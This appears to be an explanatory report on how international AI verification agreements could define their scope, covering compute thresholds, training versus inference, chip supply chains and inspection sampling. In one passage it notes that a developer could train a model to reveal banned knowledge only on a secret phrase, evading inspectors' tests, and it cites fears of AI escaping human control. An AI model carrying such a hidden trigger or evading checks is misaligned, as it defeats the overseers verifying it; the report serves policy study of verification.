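# Deciding What an AI Verification Agreement Covers, and Why Data-Centre Computing Is Hard to Verify

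## Why must negotiators settle the scope before anything else?

Under an AI verification agreement, states accept common rules on building or using artificial intelligence (AI) and let one another check compliance. Researchers have proposed several such agreements. Most of these researchers fear that the most capable AI systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control, and they doubt that any state will hold back alone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, most of which rely on controlling the specialised chips that AI runs on. Any such agreement needs a scope, meaning the activities, sites and equipment that its rules and checks cover.

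### What verification does

Verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three purposes for it, taken from *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Verification detects violations, ideally early enough for the other parties to respond. It also deters violations, even when the checks are far from perfect, because a government considering cheating cannot be sure of going undetected. Finally, it gives honest parties an official and continuing way to show that they comply. However, checks do little against a government that does not mind being caught, and a government that cheats but passes an inspection may cite the result as proof of compliance.

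States want this information because each fears being the only one to stop racing ahead, even if both would prefer a world where neither races to one where both do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. According to Harack and colleagues, the threat of retaliation can keep two rivals honest if they expect to deal with each other repeatedly and each can see when the other cheats. How much certainty governments ask for depends on the stakes. They did not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved its verification problem, which took decades. But they accepted the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. An agreement on AI would probably need strong checks because of the strategic value states may see in the technology.

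Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the state showing its compliance, and the Verifier is the state or international body checking it. In a treaty between two rivals, each usually plays both roles. The Verifier can also be a third party, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for civilian nuclear material.

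Verification can be unilateral or cooperative. In unilateral verification, the Verifier works without the other side's help, using satellites, intelligence and open sources. Arms-control treaties call these capabilities "national technical means", and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them alone to check the limits on missile launchers in their 1972 SALT I agreement. In cooperative verification, the Prover takes part, for instance by admitting inspectors. Negotiators often combine the two. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of land-based missiles. For three years, it also required the Soviet Union to slide open the roofs of certain silos at six hours' notice, up to six times a year, so that American satellites could look for banned missiles inside. A state can also act as Prover without a treaty, by following a detailed protocol of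 its own, based on open data, to prove its compliance to an international audience. Patton and Podvig (2025) call this demonstrative verification in *Verification Without a Treaty*.

A state trying to verify an AI agreement on its own can use satellites to find another state's large data centres, but it has no reliable way to learn from outside what calculations are running in them.

### The terms of AI computing

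Developers make AI models from data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute. Compute means either the hardware used for AI or the amount of calculation done on it. Most of the relevant hardware is AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres, unlike the graphics cards in home computers.

The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total work is measured in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful models of that year at about 10^25 FLOP each. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match it. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, so it would need more than 300 years for 10^25 FLOP. At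 that speed, 10,000 H100s would need about twelve days, but real jobs run below peak speed and would take some weeks. A site with that many chips draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or a computing speed, above which a rule applies.

A model's life has three phases. Training creates the model, and the 10^25 figure refers to this phase. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's behaviour, often with far less computation. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The share of computation that each phase takes changes as developers' methods change, so choosing which phases to regulate is itself a substantial decision.

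### What an inspector would have to know

Suppose two states sign a one-sentence treaty promising not to carry out dangerous AI training. An inspector visits a building where 20,000 AI chips are all in use, and the operator says they are fine-tuning last year's model. The treaty does not specify whether fine-tuning counts as training, so the inspector cannot tell from this answer whether the operator is violating it.

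"Dangerous" is even harder to define. Nobody can test what an unfinished model will do once it is complete, so the parties need a stand-in for danger that an inspector can measure. They might choose the amount of computation, the score on an agreed test, or the presence of certain data, such as the genetic sequences of pathogens. The inspector would then need to examine records of chip use, the model itself, or the training files, respectively. If the parties choose computation, they must also say how to add it up. Harack and colleagues note that developers can already train one leading model across several data centres, so a Verifier would have to work out whether jobs at different places and times belong to the same model. The parties also need to decide whose training it is when a foreign company rents the chips.

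A usable sentence might forbid each party, and any company on its territory, from using more than 10^26 FLOP in total to train and fine-tune any one model on listed types of AI chip, whether at one site or several. That gives inspectors something to count. But Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on FLOP may be checkable and still fail to address the harm the parties had in mind, and they treat translating policy aims into technical rules as an unsolved problem.

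### Why the definitions come first

In 1978 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the principle that the form of verification in any agreement should depend on the agreement's "purposes, scope and nature". In the AI scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, organisations declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for, and the Verifier checks that the declarations are correct and complete. The Verifier can't tell whether a declaration is complete unless the agreement specifies which chips it must cover. Baker and colleagues set the boundary at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, but they concede that this is loose and that policymakers would need exact figures. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise say that an agreement based on a compute threshold has to name the chip types it tracks.

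The scope also determines how much the checks cost and how intrusive they are. UNIDIR gives the example of chemical plants. Monitoring every plant in the world continuously would be ruinously expensive, and nobody can track every chemical that might go into a weapon. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorted the chemicals of concern into three schedules and set a different level of checking for each.

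The INF Treaty shows how an agreement's scope can affect how much inspection it needs. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside and which the Soviet Union kept making at a former SS-20 plant in Votkinsk. To tell the two apart, the United States won the right to keep up to thirty inspectors at the plant around the clock, with equipment to measure, weigh and X-ray rail cars. Because the treaty gave both sides equal rights, Soviet inspectors did similar monitoring at a plant in Utah. The monitoring lasted thirteen years. Violations were simpler to define where the treaty banned a class of missile outright, because any such missile found after the elimination period was a violation.

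That last point suggests that negotiators need not always settle the scope first. In the INF talks, the expected difficulty of verification influenced the scope. According to UNIDIR, negotiators banned all the missiles instead of allowing each side a few partly because zero is easier to verify. Researchers also do not need a settled scope to make progress on tools. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research while leaving open which research the ban would cover. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, since the Verifier must always establish which models, data and code the Prover used.

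Still, the tools can't be used until someone defines what the agreement restricts. One of Scher's candidate tools is an AI reviewer that reads a company's code and flags restricted research, such as a novel training algorithm, but someone has to tell it what counts as novel. Negotiators who run short of time sometimes leave such details until after signature, and UNIDIR judges that this can make a treaty easier to conclude and harder to carry out. Scope therefore comes first mainly as a matter of logic. In practice, the parties will probably draft a scope, estimate what it would take to verify, and then revise it.

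### Which commitments can anyone check?

Some promises cannot be verified even in theory. Harack and colleagues count a commitment as verifiable in theory only if keeping or breaking it would leave evidence that the Verifier could in principle obtain. A rule about where particular chips are located meets this standard, unlike a pledge about beliefs or intentions, which may still help to build norms. Verifying a commitment in practice also depends on the available tools and on what the Prover is willing to reveal, since proving compliance can expose secrets.

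Negotiators can sometimes make a rule about intentions verifiable by rewriting it. "No training for military purposes" refers to a state of mind, so they could instead limit the use of weapons data in training, because an inspector or a program can search files. The rewritten rule is narrower, and a state might well train a militarily useful model without any such data.

Even well-defined rules can be hard to verify, because it is usually easier to prove that something exists than that it does not. A state can show that it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it. To show that it lacks the capability, or that no secret team is working on it, the state would have to rule out every place where the capability or the team might be. Even if it publishes its laws and opens its known laboratories, a suspicious rival will still wonder about unknown ones. Most AI agreements that impose meaningful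 limits contain a negative claim, such as "we have done no training above the threshold", which covers everything the state has done.

Declarations shrink the problem. Once a state has listed its sites, chips and large jobs, the Verifier has a finite set of positive claims to test, and can look separately for things missing from the list. Baker and colleagues break the task down into four checks:

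- that the declared jobs really took place as described;
- that those jobs obeyed the rules;
- that the declared chips did no other large jobs;
- that no large undeclared groups of chips exist.

A rational cheat will target the weakest of the four checks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it, however strong the other three are. Small violations spread across several checks could also add up to a large one.

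The finite stock of chips helps with the third check. If the Verifier knows how much computing power a state has, every hour of confirmed, permitted work leaves less for anything else. If a hypothetical state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and the Verifier has accounted for 95 per cent of their capacity, the unexplained remainder equals 5,000 chips. At peak speed, those chips could do 10^24 FLOP in under three days, 10^25 in a little over three weeks, and 10^26 in about seven and a half months. Whether 95 per cent is enough therefore depends on where the parties set the threshold, which is a question of scope.

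This accounting works only for chips that the Verifier knows about. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten report, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. That leaves about 4.5 million without a named owner, roughly a quarter of them attributed to China. A state might also make chips in secret. Harack and colleagues reply that finite resources still help the Verifier a little, because money and engineers used for known production are not available for hidden production. The Verifier can therefore make a rough estimate of the uncertainty, though this is much less informative than a count of the chips.

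### The question as Harack and colleagues put it

Harack and colleagues consider "What activities need to be verified?" a central political question in negotiating any verifiable agreement. They accept that the answer could involve many domains, then discuss one of them, compute hardware. Here the question is whether an agreement should cover only the newest AI chips, older generations too, or even consumer graphics cards. They suggest that states might start with the newest chips and include more hardware later.

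They treat how much computing an agreement covers as a separate question from how certain the Verifier must be. They give the example of a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of the Prover's computing hardware, and ask how much the other 20 per cent should worry the Verifier. They offer no general answer, because it depends on why the parties wanted the agreement. A state that wants early warning of a rival's largest projects could perhaps accept the gap, but one that fears a single secret model could not.

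A practical reason for the narrow focus on hardware is that hardware controls are the main means Harack and colleagues propose for making rules on data-centre computation verifiable. They rate such rules as unverifiable today and probably verifiable after a few years of serious effort. But a list of chips settles only part of the scope. In the invented treaty, the inspector would know from the list which machines to look at, but "training" and "dangerous" would be as vague as before.

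## Which stages of AI development and use could be covered?

Once the parties have listed the chips, they must decide which computing jobs on those chips the rules cover. A model can pass through four stages that an agreement could regulate: training, fine-tuning, inference in a data centre and, for some models, installation in a device that moves around, such as a car or drone.

### Training

The most obvious training rule is a limit on size, which the parties could set in FLOP or in parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Harack and colleagues list several others. A treaty could ban certain data, such as data useful for making biological or chemical weapons, or certain methods, such as kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that produce systems able to plan far ahead. It could also require every new model to start from random numbers whose source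 the Verifier can check, so that nobody can present a continued training run as a new one.

To check such rules, the Verifier needs a training plan that describes the data, algorithms and settings in enough detail to rebuild the model. It also needs evidence that the developer followed the plan. The developer can save intermediate versions of the model, and the Verifier can repeat parts of the calculation to check that one version leads to the next. Repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original training.

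The parties could also take a cruder approach that needs much less information, which is to restrict how chips are connected to one another. This would make very large models slower and more expensive to train without revealing what anyone was training. It would also slow legitimate work, and Harack and colleagues doubt that it could amount to a real ban.

Even a strict data rule may not prevent the danger it is aimed at, since a model might work out something dangerous from widely available science. A training rule also does not cover models that already exist.

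### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuning rule might forbid developers to remove a model's safeguards, or require new safety tests after any change. Such a rule would be hard to verify because fine-tuning takes little computation, typically less than 1 per cent of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that means less than 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in little more than a day at peak speed.

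How hard it is to verify limits on fine-tuning depends heavily on what the state promises. It might promise that particular chips do only permitted fine-tuning, which the Verifier could check much as it checks training. Or it might promise that nobody ever alters a particular model in a forbidden way, which requires control of every copy. Harack and colleagues suggest either keeping all copies in a few guarded places or building models that resist fine-tuning. Researchers have had some early success with resistant models, but users could not adapt these models or repair faults they found. Once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, this second promise is almost impossible to keep.

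Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared have a separate rule for computation done after initial training.

### Inference in data centres

Rules on inference could specify which models may run, how much computation each user may use, which topics are off limits, and who may access sensitive abilities. The first is the easiest to check, because the Verifier can compute a fingerprint of the running model (a short code that changes if anyone alters the parameters) and compare it with the fingerprint of the model that inspectors tested. Enforcing a ban on topics is harder because a person or program has to read users' requests and the model's answers.

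Harack and colleagues consider inference generally harder to regulate than development. People use models in many places, on varied equipment and for purposes that they may have good reason to keep private. Even a small amount of use might help someone design a weapon, so the Verifier may have to examine a large share of all requests. Most existing methods of proving that a given model produced a given answer also take many times longer than producing the answer. The rules apply only on chips that the agreement covers, so someone with a copy of the model can avoid them by using other chips.

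### Models in mobile devices

Putting an AI-enabled device into use takes three steps: developing the model, loading it onto the device, and switching the device on in the field. A treaty could require that only tested models be loaded onto devices, or it could bar the AI from controlling certain functions. Inspectors could check the model's fingerprint when it is loaded, but the owner could change the model with a software update the next day.

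Simple rules can be built into the device itself. Consumer GPS receivers, for example, must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. But checking how an AI model behaves takes far more computation than checking a speed. Armed forces or power companies also might not accept equipment that could switch itself off. Of the rules that Harack and colleagues examine, detailed rules for mobile devices are the hardest to verify, especially when the devices are weapons.

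### Early rules or late ones?

These difficulties grow from one stage to the next, which is one argument for regulating the early stages. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and equipment, so few organisations can do it, and they leave large traces. Harack and colleagues estimate that training even a moderately significant model costs at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Early rules also affect every later stage, because nobody can copy, fine-tune or misuse a model that was never trained.

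Another argument, from the study of war, is that states may find it easier to bargain over the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than over power itself, such as tanks. Giving up tanks weakens a state at once, while a cap on steel limits how fast either side can grow stronger. Harack and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how much AI will matter militarily or economically, and that a rule about how people make AI systems should hold up under more of the possible outcomes than a rule about one particular use.

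In one speculative example, two rivals agree to do all major AI development in large data centres at known locations, while their armed forces run finished models in shipping containers whose locations stay secret. If the agreement collapses, each side can attack the other's development sites. But the attacked side probably keeps some of the AI it needs to fight, so there is less to gain from striking first. The scheme assumes that only development, not inference, can shift the balance of power.

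The main objection to early rules is that they are blunt. Suppose a bank's security engineer asks a model to find weaknesses in the bank's login page, and a criminal makes the same request about the same page. The same answer would help both. A rule on training can either remove the model's skill for both people or leave it for both. Only a rule on use can reserve the skill for people who have shown who they are, but this requires identity checks and much more access to private information. Harack and colleagues, who favour early rules, concede that these are "too blunt to solve every governance problem".

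The parties can regulate more than one stage, and checks at a later stage can help enforce rules about an earlier one. For example, if a treaty bans training on pathogen data, inspectors can test the finished model for knowledge it could have got only from such data. This test can miss violations, because a developer might train the model to reveal the knowledge only when the user enters a secret phrase.

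Early rules also depend on training being a good guide to what a model can eventually do. If it isn't, a limit on training computation will miss dangerous systems however well the Verifier checks compliance.

### How heavier inference weakens a training limit

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Its results improved as it used more computation on each question, with no further training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines what this means for rules based on training compute. It cites estimates that using ten times more inference computation improves a model about as much as using three to ten times more in its initial training. If the gains continued through four tenfold increases, using 10,000 times more inference computation would improve a model about as much as using 81 to 10,000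 times more in training.

In Ord's example, which lies within that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. A treaty that capped training at 10^26 FLOP would allow the first model but prohibit the second. Few developers could afford to spend so much on every question, but a government that cared about only a handful, such as how to make a particular weapon, might accept the cost.

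But the gains from extra inference often level off after it has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and going further takes substantial research. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that used a great deal of computation. For these reasons, Ord thinks training thresholds need adjusting but does not say governments should abandon them. One possible adjustment is a second, lower threshold, say 10^24 FLOP, for models fine-tuned for long reasoning. This would make the rule much less clear, because inspectors would have to judge what a developer's fine-tuning was for. Another option is to regulate models by what they can do in tests, provided the testers allow them plenty of inference.

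Existing law has barely begun to cover inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the European Union's AI Act, a revoked United States order and Britain's emerging rules all attach duties to training computation and none to inference. This slightly overstates the gap in European law because, as Ord points out, under the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, developers should take inference into account when they assess risks. Inference therefore matters once a model is covered, but heavy inference alone does not push a model over the Act's threshold.

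*Beyond Training* also rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen use technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. But Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and a treaty between rival powers has to allow for such a state. A domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies is in a much better position.

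### How much computation would a training rule miss?

Published estimates of how AI computation divides between training and inference differ widely. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) attributes nearly 70 per cent of recent AI data-centre capacity to training and predicts a shift towards inference over the next five to ten years. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site and a weaker source, reports that inference already accounts for about two-thirds of all AI compute, up from one-third in 2023. A treaty that covered only training would miss about 30 per cent of the computation by the first estimate and about two-thirds by the second.

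Part of the gap may come from what people count as training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that AI companies use most of their research computation for experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that they never release. Counting only final training runs therefore gives a much smaller share for training than counting all research.

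A leading company's accounts also don't show how a whole country divides its AI compute among the stages of development and use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

The trend towards inference is clearer than its present share of computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. These figures measure what the chips could do, not how their owners used them. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A treaty that assumes inference will remain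 a minor use of computing would be risky.

### Can a treaty still separate training from inference?

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". One reason is that developers can now add abilities through fine-tuning and heavier inference as well as initial training. Another is that some newer models use only part of their network for any given input, which makes it less clear which computation a rule should count.

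Generating synthetic training data blurs the line between training and inference. A developer can run an existing model on millions of mathematics problems, keep the correct answers, and train the next model on them. The chips are doing inference when they produce the answers, but the purpose is training. Ord says that such work counts towards the EU's training threshold. A treaty could use the same definition, but inspectors would then need to know how the answers were used afterwards, which they could not learn by observing the chips as they ran. Models that keep learning while people use them make training and inference even harder to separate.

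Coverage also depends on when a rule takes effect. A developer can train a very large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold. A treaty that counts all training would cover the large model. The EU's rules, as Ord describes them, require oversight only when a company puts a model on the European market, so a company could keep a powerful model for internal use without outsiders knowing.

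Verifying a treaty that restricts only training still requires checking claims about inference, because the same chips can usually do both. If a state says that 60,000 of its chips only answered customers' questions last month, the Verifier needs some way to confirm it.

### Baker and colleagues' answer: scale instead of stage

Baker and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by setting a threshold based on the amount of computation. They call AI work "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, whether to develop models or to run them. The chips can be in many places, provided that one organisation controls them. As a rough guide, 5,000 H100s running for three months could do about 4 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. The definition does not specify a chip model, because industrial equipment may later become consumer equipment. Baker and colleagues add that a much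 higher threshold, at hundreds of thousands of chips, may be practical, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

Within this scope, they consider any rule the parties can express as a measurable property of models, data or code. "Data" includes users' requests and the model's answers as well as training material, and "code" mainly means the model's design and training algorithms. They give examples in a table of hypothetical rules.

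A rule could require developers to publish the training computation of every large model. The Verifier can calculate that number from the model's design and training data. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so training a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). A developer who published a much lower figure would have to hide part of the model or part of the data from the Verifier.

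A second rule would halt work on a model while its risks are unmanageable. Breaking this rule would leave evidence that an inspector could look for. Further development would create a new model with higher performance and a suspicious training history, while further deployment would produce new answers from the halted model. The parties would still have to agree which risks count as unmanageable.

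The table also includes a rule requiring companies to take safety precautions when they deploy a model at large scale. The parties could define these precautions as filters on requests and checks on answers. The Verifier could then search the records for requests that the filters should have stopped.

The scope leaves out small models and the small-scale use of large ones. It also leaves out small parts of large projects, so the methods should be able to show that 90 per cent of a model's training data follows a rule, but not necessarily all of it. Baker and colleagues give two main reasons. Checking small jobs would mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even home computers. It would also need much more precise methods, because verification often relies on samples and estimates, in which a small violation looks like random error. They also see the limit as a protection against government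 overreach. But they admit that a leading model might be dangerous even in small-scale use, and that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A treaty with this scope could slow a race to build the most powerful systems but do little about a laboratory running a dangerous model on a few dozen chips.

### When should the Verifier check?

Checks can come before, during or after the activity, and Harack and colleagues go through these options for training. If the Verifier examines the training plan beforehand, it can stop a forbidden run from starting, for instance by keeping the chips locked until it approves the plan. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so an early check covers only the inputs to training.

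Checks during training can catch a dangerous ability as it appears, in time to stop the training. They have to be automatic, quick and cheap to run, because the Verifier will repeat them many times. The developer may learn the test questions and prepare for them if the checks run on its machines, but running them elsewhere means moving so much data that the work slows down.

After training, the Verifier can take its time and examine nearly everything, including the finished model, but by then a forbidden model may already exist. The Prover may still insist on a delay to reduce the risk that the checks expose its secrets, while the Verifier wants to shorten the time a violation can go unnoticed. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin with checks after training and move them to earlier stages over the years.

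Choosing when to check is harder for inference, because a model answers in seconds. Checking an answer before it reaches the user allows it to be blocked but slows the service, while later checks can be thorough but cover only a sample. In one scheme, the Prover first sends the Verifier a cryptographic commitment for each exchange, a short code that locks in the record without revealing it. The Verifier then picks exchanges at random to check, and can detect any change the Prover has made to their records.

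How well sampling works depends on how common violations are. If one answer in a thousand breaks the rules, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. If only one in a billion does, even a sample of a million has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Sampling can therefore show whether a company is running a banned model for its customers, but stopping one person from getting one dangerous answer requires a check before that person receives it.

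## Why regulate chips rather than data, algorithms or people?

Most researchers would have the Verifier start by counting chips, whichever stage of AI an agreement regulates. Negotiators could instead try to control the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need, but all three would be much harder for a Verifier to track.

### Data, algorithms and people

A training set of 10^13 tokens takes up roughly 40 terabytes as plain text, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Copying it leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector can't tell from the original whether copies exist. Developers can also generate new data with models they already have. A state can let inspectors examine the data behind one declared training run, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a dataset. Finished models raise the same problem, since a model with 10^11 parameters, stored at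 two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card.

Algorithms are smaller still. A better training method may be a few pages of code, or an idea that one engineer can explain to another. Two teams can also discover it separately, so even perfect secrecy in one country wouldn't keep it out of another.

People are easier to find than ideas, and inspectors can interview them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim, including those about models and chip production. But an inspector can't follow what every engineer in a country is working on, and engineers keep their knowledge when they change jobs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, five protect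 whistleblowers, and only two would monitor where AI researchers work. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, so monitoring human researchers will probably reveal less over time.

A chip can be in only one place and do only one job at a time. Large numbers of chips also need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Harack and colleagues therefore think verifiable controls are easier to apply to hardware than to data or algorithms. They also expect rules about chips to stay relevant even if developers' methods change, because AI has to run on some kind of hardware and specialised chips do the work far better than other machines.

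Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made this case early and fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is detectable, because large AI jobs need conspicuous facilities; excludable, because a government can stop someone from getting the chips, for example through export controls; and quantifiable, because people can count chips and the operations they perform. They also argued that the supply chain for compute is extremely concentrated.

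Events since then have qualified each of these claims. Developers can spread a training job over several smaller sites, making it less conspicuous. Ansari points out that American export controls alone do not reveal whether a buyer has passed chips on through a third country, or whether someone without chips is renting them over the internet. Governments that use compute in their rules have relied on developers' own counts and have set up no independent technical means of checking them.

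An agreement could also regulate data centres rather than individual chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one and because a state may be able to hide a building. Chips are also closer to the activity the parties want to control, and they come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

### How few firms make the chips?

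The table shows the steps that matter most for a Verifier. It follows Koopmanschap and Barten's account, which draws on Sastry and colleagues and on Epoch AI's 2026 data.

| Step | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest circuit patterns | ASML (Netherlands) alone |
| Fabrication | A factory turns silicon wafers into processors | TSMC (Taiwan) makes almost all advanced ones |
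| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory feeds data to the processor quickly | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced packaging | A plant joins the processor and its memory in one unit | TSMC dominates, with no rival of similar scale or yield |

With so few firms involved, a Verifier could follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared site. The Verifier could also check the records from each step against the others. If the three memory makers shipped enough memory for a million AI chips but the packaging plants reported only 900,000, someone would have to explain the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for leading AI chips are too large and complex for any state to build secretly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If tracking failed, the parties could stop production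 altogether by shutting a handful of plants.

Nobody could do anything comparable for data or algorithms. But the argument from concentration applies only to new chips. The Verifier has to use declarations and searches to find the millions already sold.

Regulating chips also depends on a few governments' cooperation. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to admit inspectors or share production records, and China would have to open its own chip factories. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier because they leave AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to take part. But the same controls give an excluded country a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and two supply chains would be harder for a Verifier to monitor than one.

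Ansari warns that this concentration is already weakening. He cites an estimate that verification features built into chips need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. If the work had begun in spring 2026, the features would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks a few firms may dominate production for about as long as this would take, so states that wait for the technology could lose much of the advantage it was meant to exploit. However, inspectors can count chips at a packaging plant without these features.

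### Why the amount of compute stands in for danger

Chips are easy to count, but researchers use the count as a measure of danger mainly because they lack a better one. Scher and Thiergart, for example, suggest that an ideal agreement might permit dangerous kinds of AI development only after an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe. But they find this goal hard even to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood, so they use a limit on training compute as a proxy.

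Scher and Thiergart have other reasons for choosing to limit the size of training runs. Size is sometimes a guide to risk, laws and policy papers already use it, and a limit on it divides neatly into tasks for a Verifier: finding the chips, setting aside those that could not support a large training run, and checking the rest. The last two reasons are about convenience, and a rule can be common and easy to analyse without tracking danger closely. They accept that a future agreement may have to focus on inference or on training after the initial phase.

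One advantage of training compute over a safety case is that the parties can estimate compute before a model exists, from the number of chips and the length of the job, without having to agree on which abilities would be dangerous.

### Is compute a poor measure of risk?

The best-known critic of this approach is Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab in 2024. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published that July, she argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models often beat larger ones, and developers can improve a model with better data or with techniques that add little or nothing to its training compute. She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were then using them, were shortsighted and likely to fail.

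Evidence since then has mostly strengthened her case. One example is the gains from heavier inference, which began to attract wide attention that September. Another came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many with far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They included some that had advanced the state of the art.

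Ansari cites an estimate that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. On that trend, a comparable training run in 2026 would have taken about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, but some of the world's most capable models evidently needed far less. A treaty with a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude releases, although they were far more capable than any model from 2024. McCandlish's figure refers to single training runs, so the total would be higher under a treaty that also counted experiments and the generation of synthetic data.

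A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. If the largest training runs double in size every six months, they grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set well above today's leading models may cover many ordinary ones a few years later. Ansari notes that the EU can update its threshold but has no automatic formula for doing so.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is only a filter. Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what to do about them. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Act doesn't ban a model for exceeding that threshold, but it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

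This reply is good where the threshold covers too much, because a mistake leads only to an unnecessary assessment. It is much weaker where the threshold covers too little, since nobody assesses a dangerous model that falls below it. It also doesn't help a treaty that forbids training above a certain size, because size alone determines what is forbidden. Negotiators who want to use the threshold as a filter would have to set it lower and agree on tests for everything above it. They would then have more chips to watch and would still have to decide what counts as dangerous.

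Even so, compute matters. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. A state with very little compute will struggle to develop leading models, however clever its methods are. A country's total compute may therefore predict its capabilities better than a single model's FLOP count predicts that model's capabilities.

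### Could an agreement limit capability directly?

If compute is only a proxy, the obvious alternative is to measure how capable the models are. As a first step, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Most of today's language models begin with pretraining, a long phase in which they learn to predict the next token in a vast body of text. If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. The pretraining loss is the average over a long test text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. Both are lower when the model predicts better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity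 of 1.

Pachocki chose this score because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, and that later methods only harness it. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models less than 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity as usually defined can't go below 1, so these numbers are presumably losses or a rescaled version. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models better.

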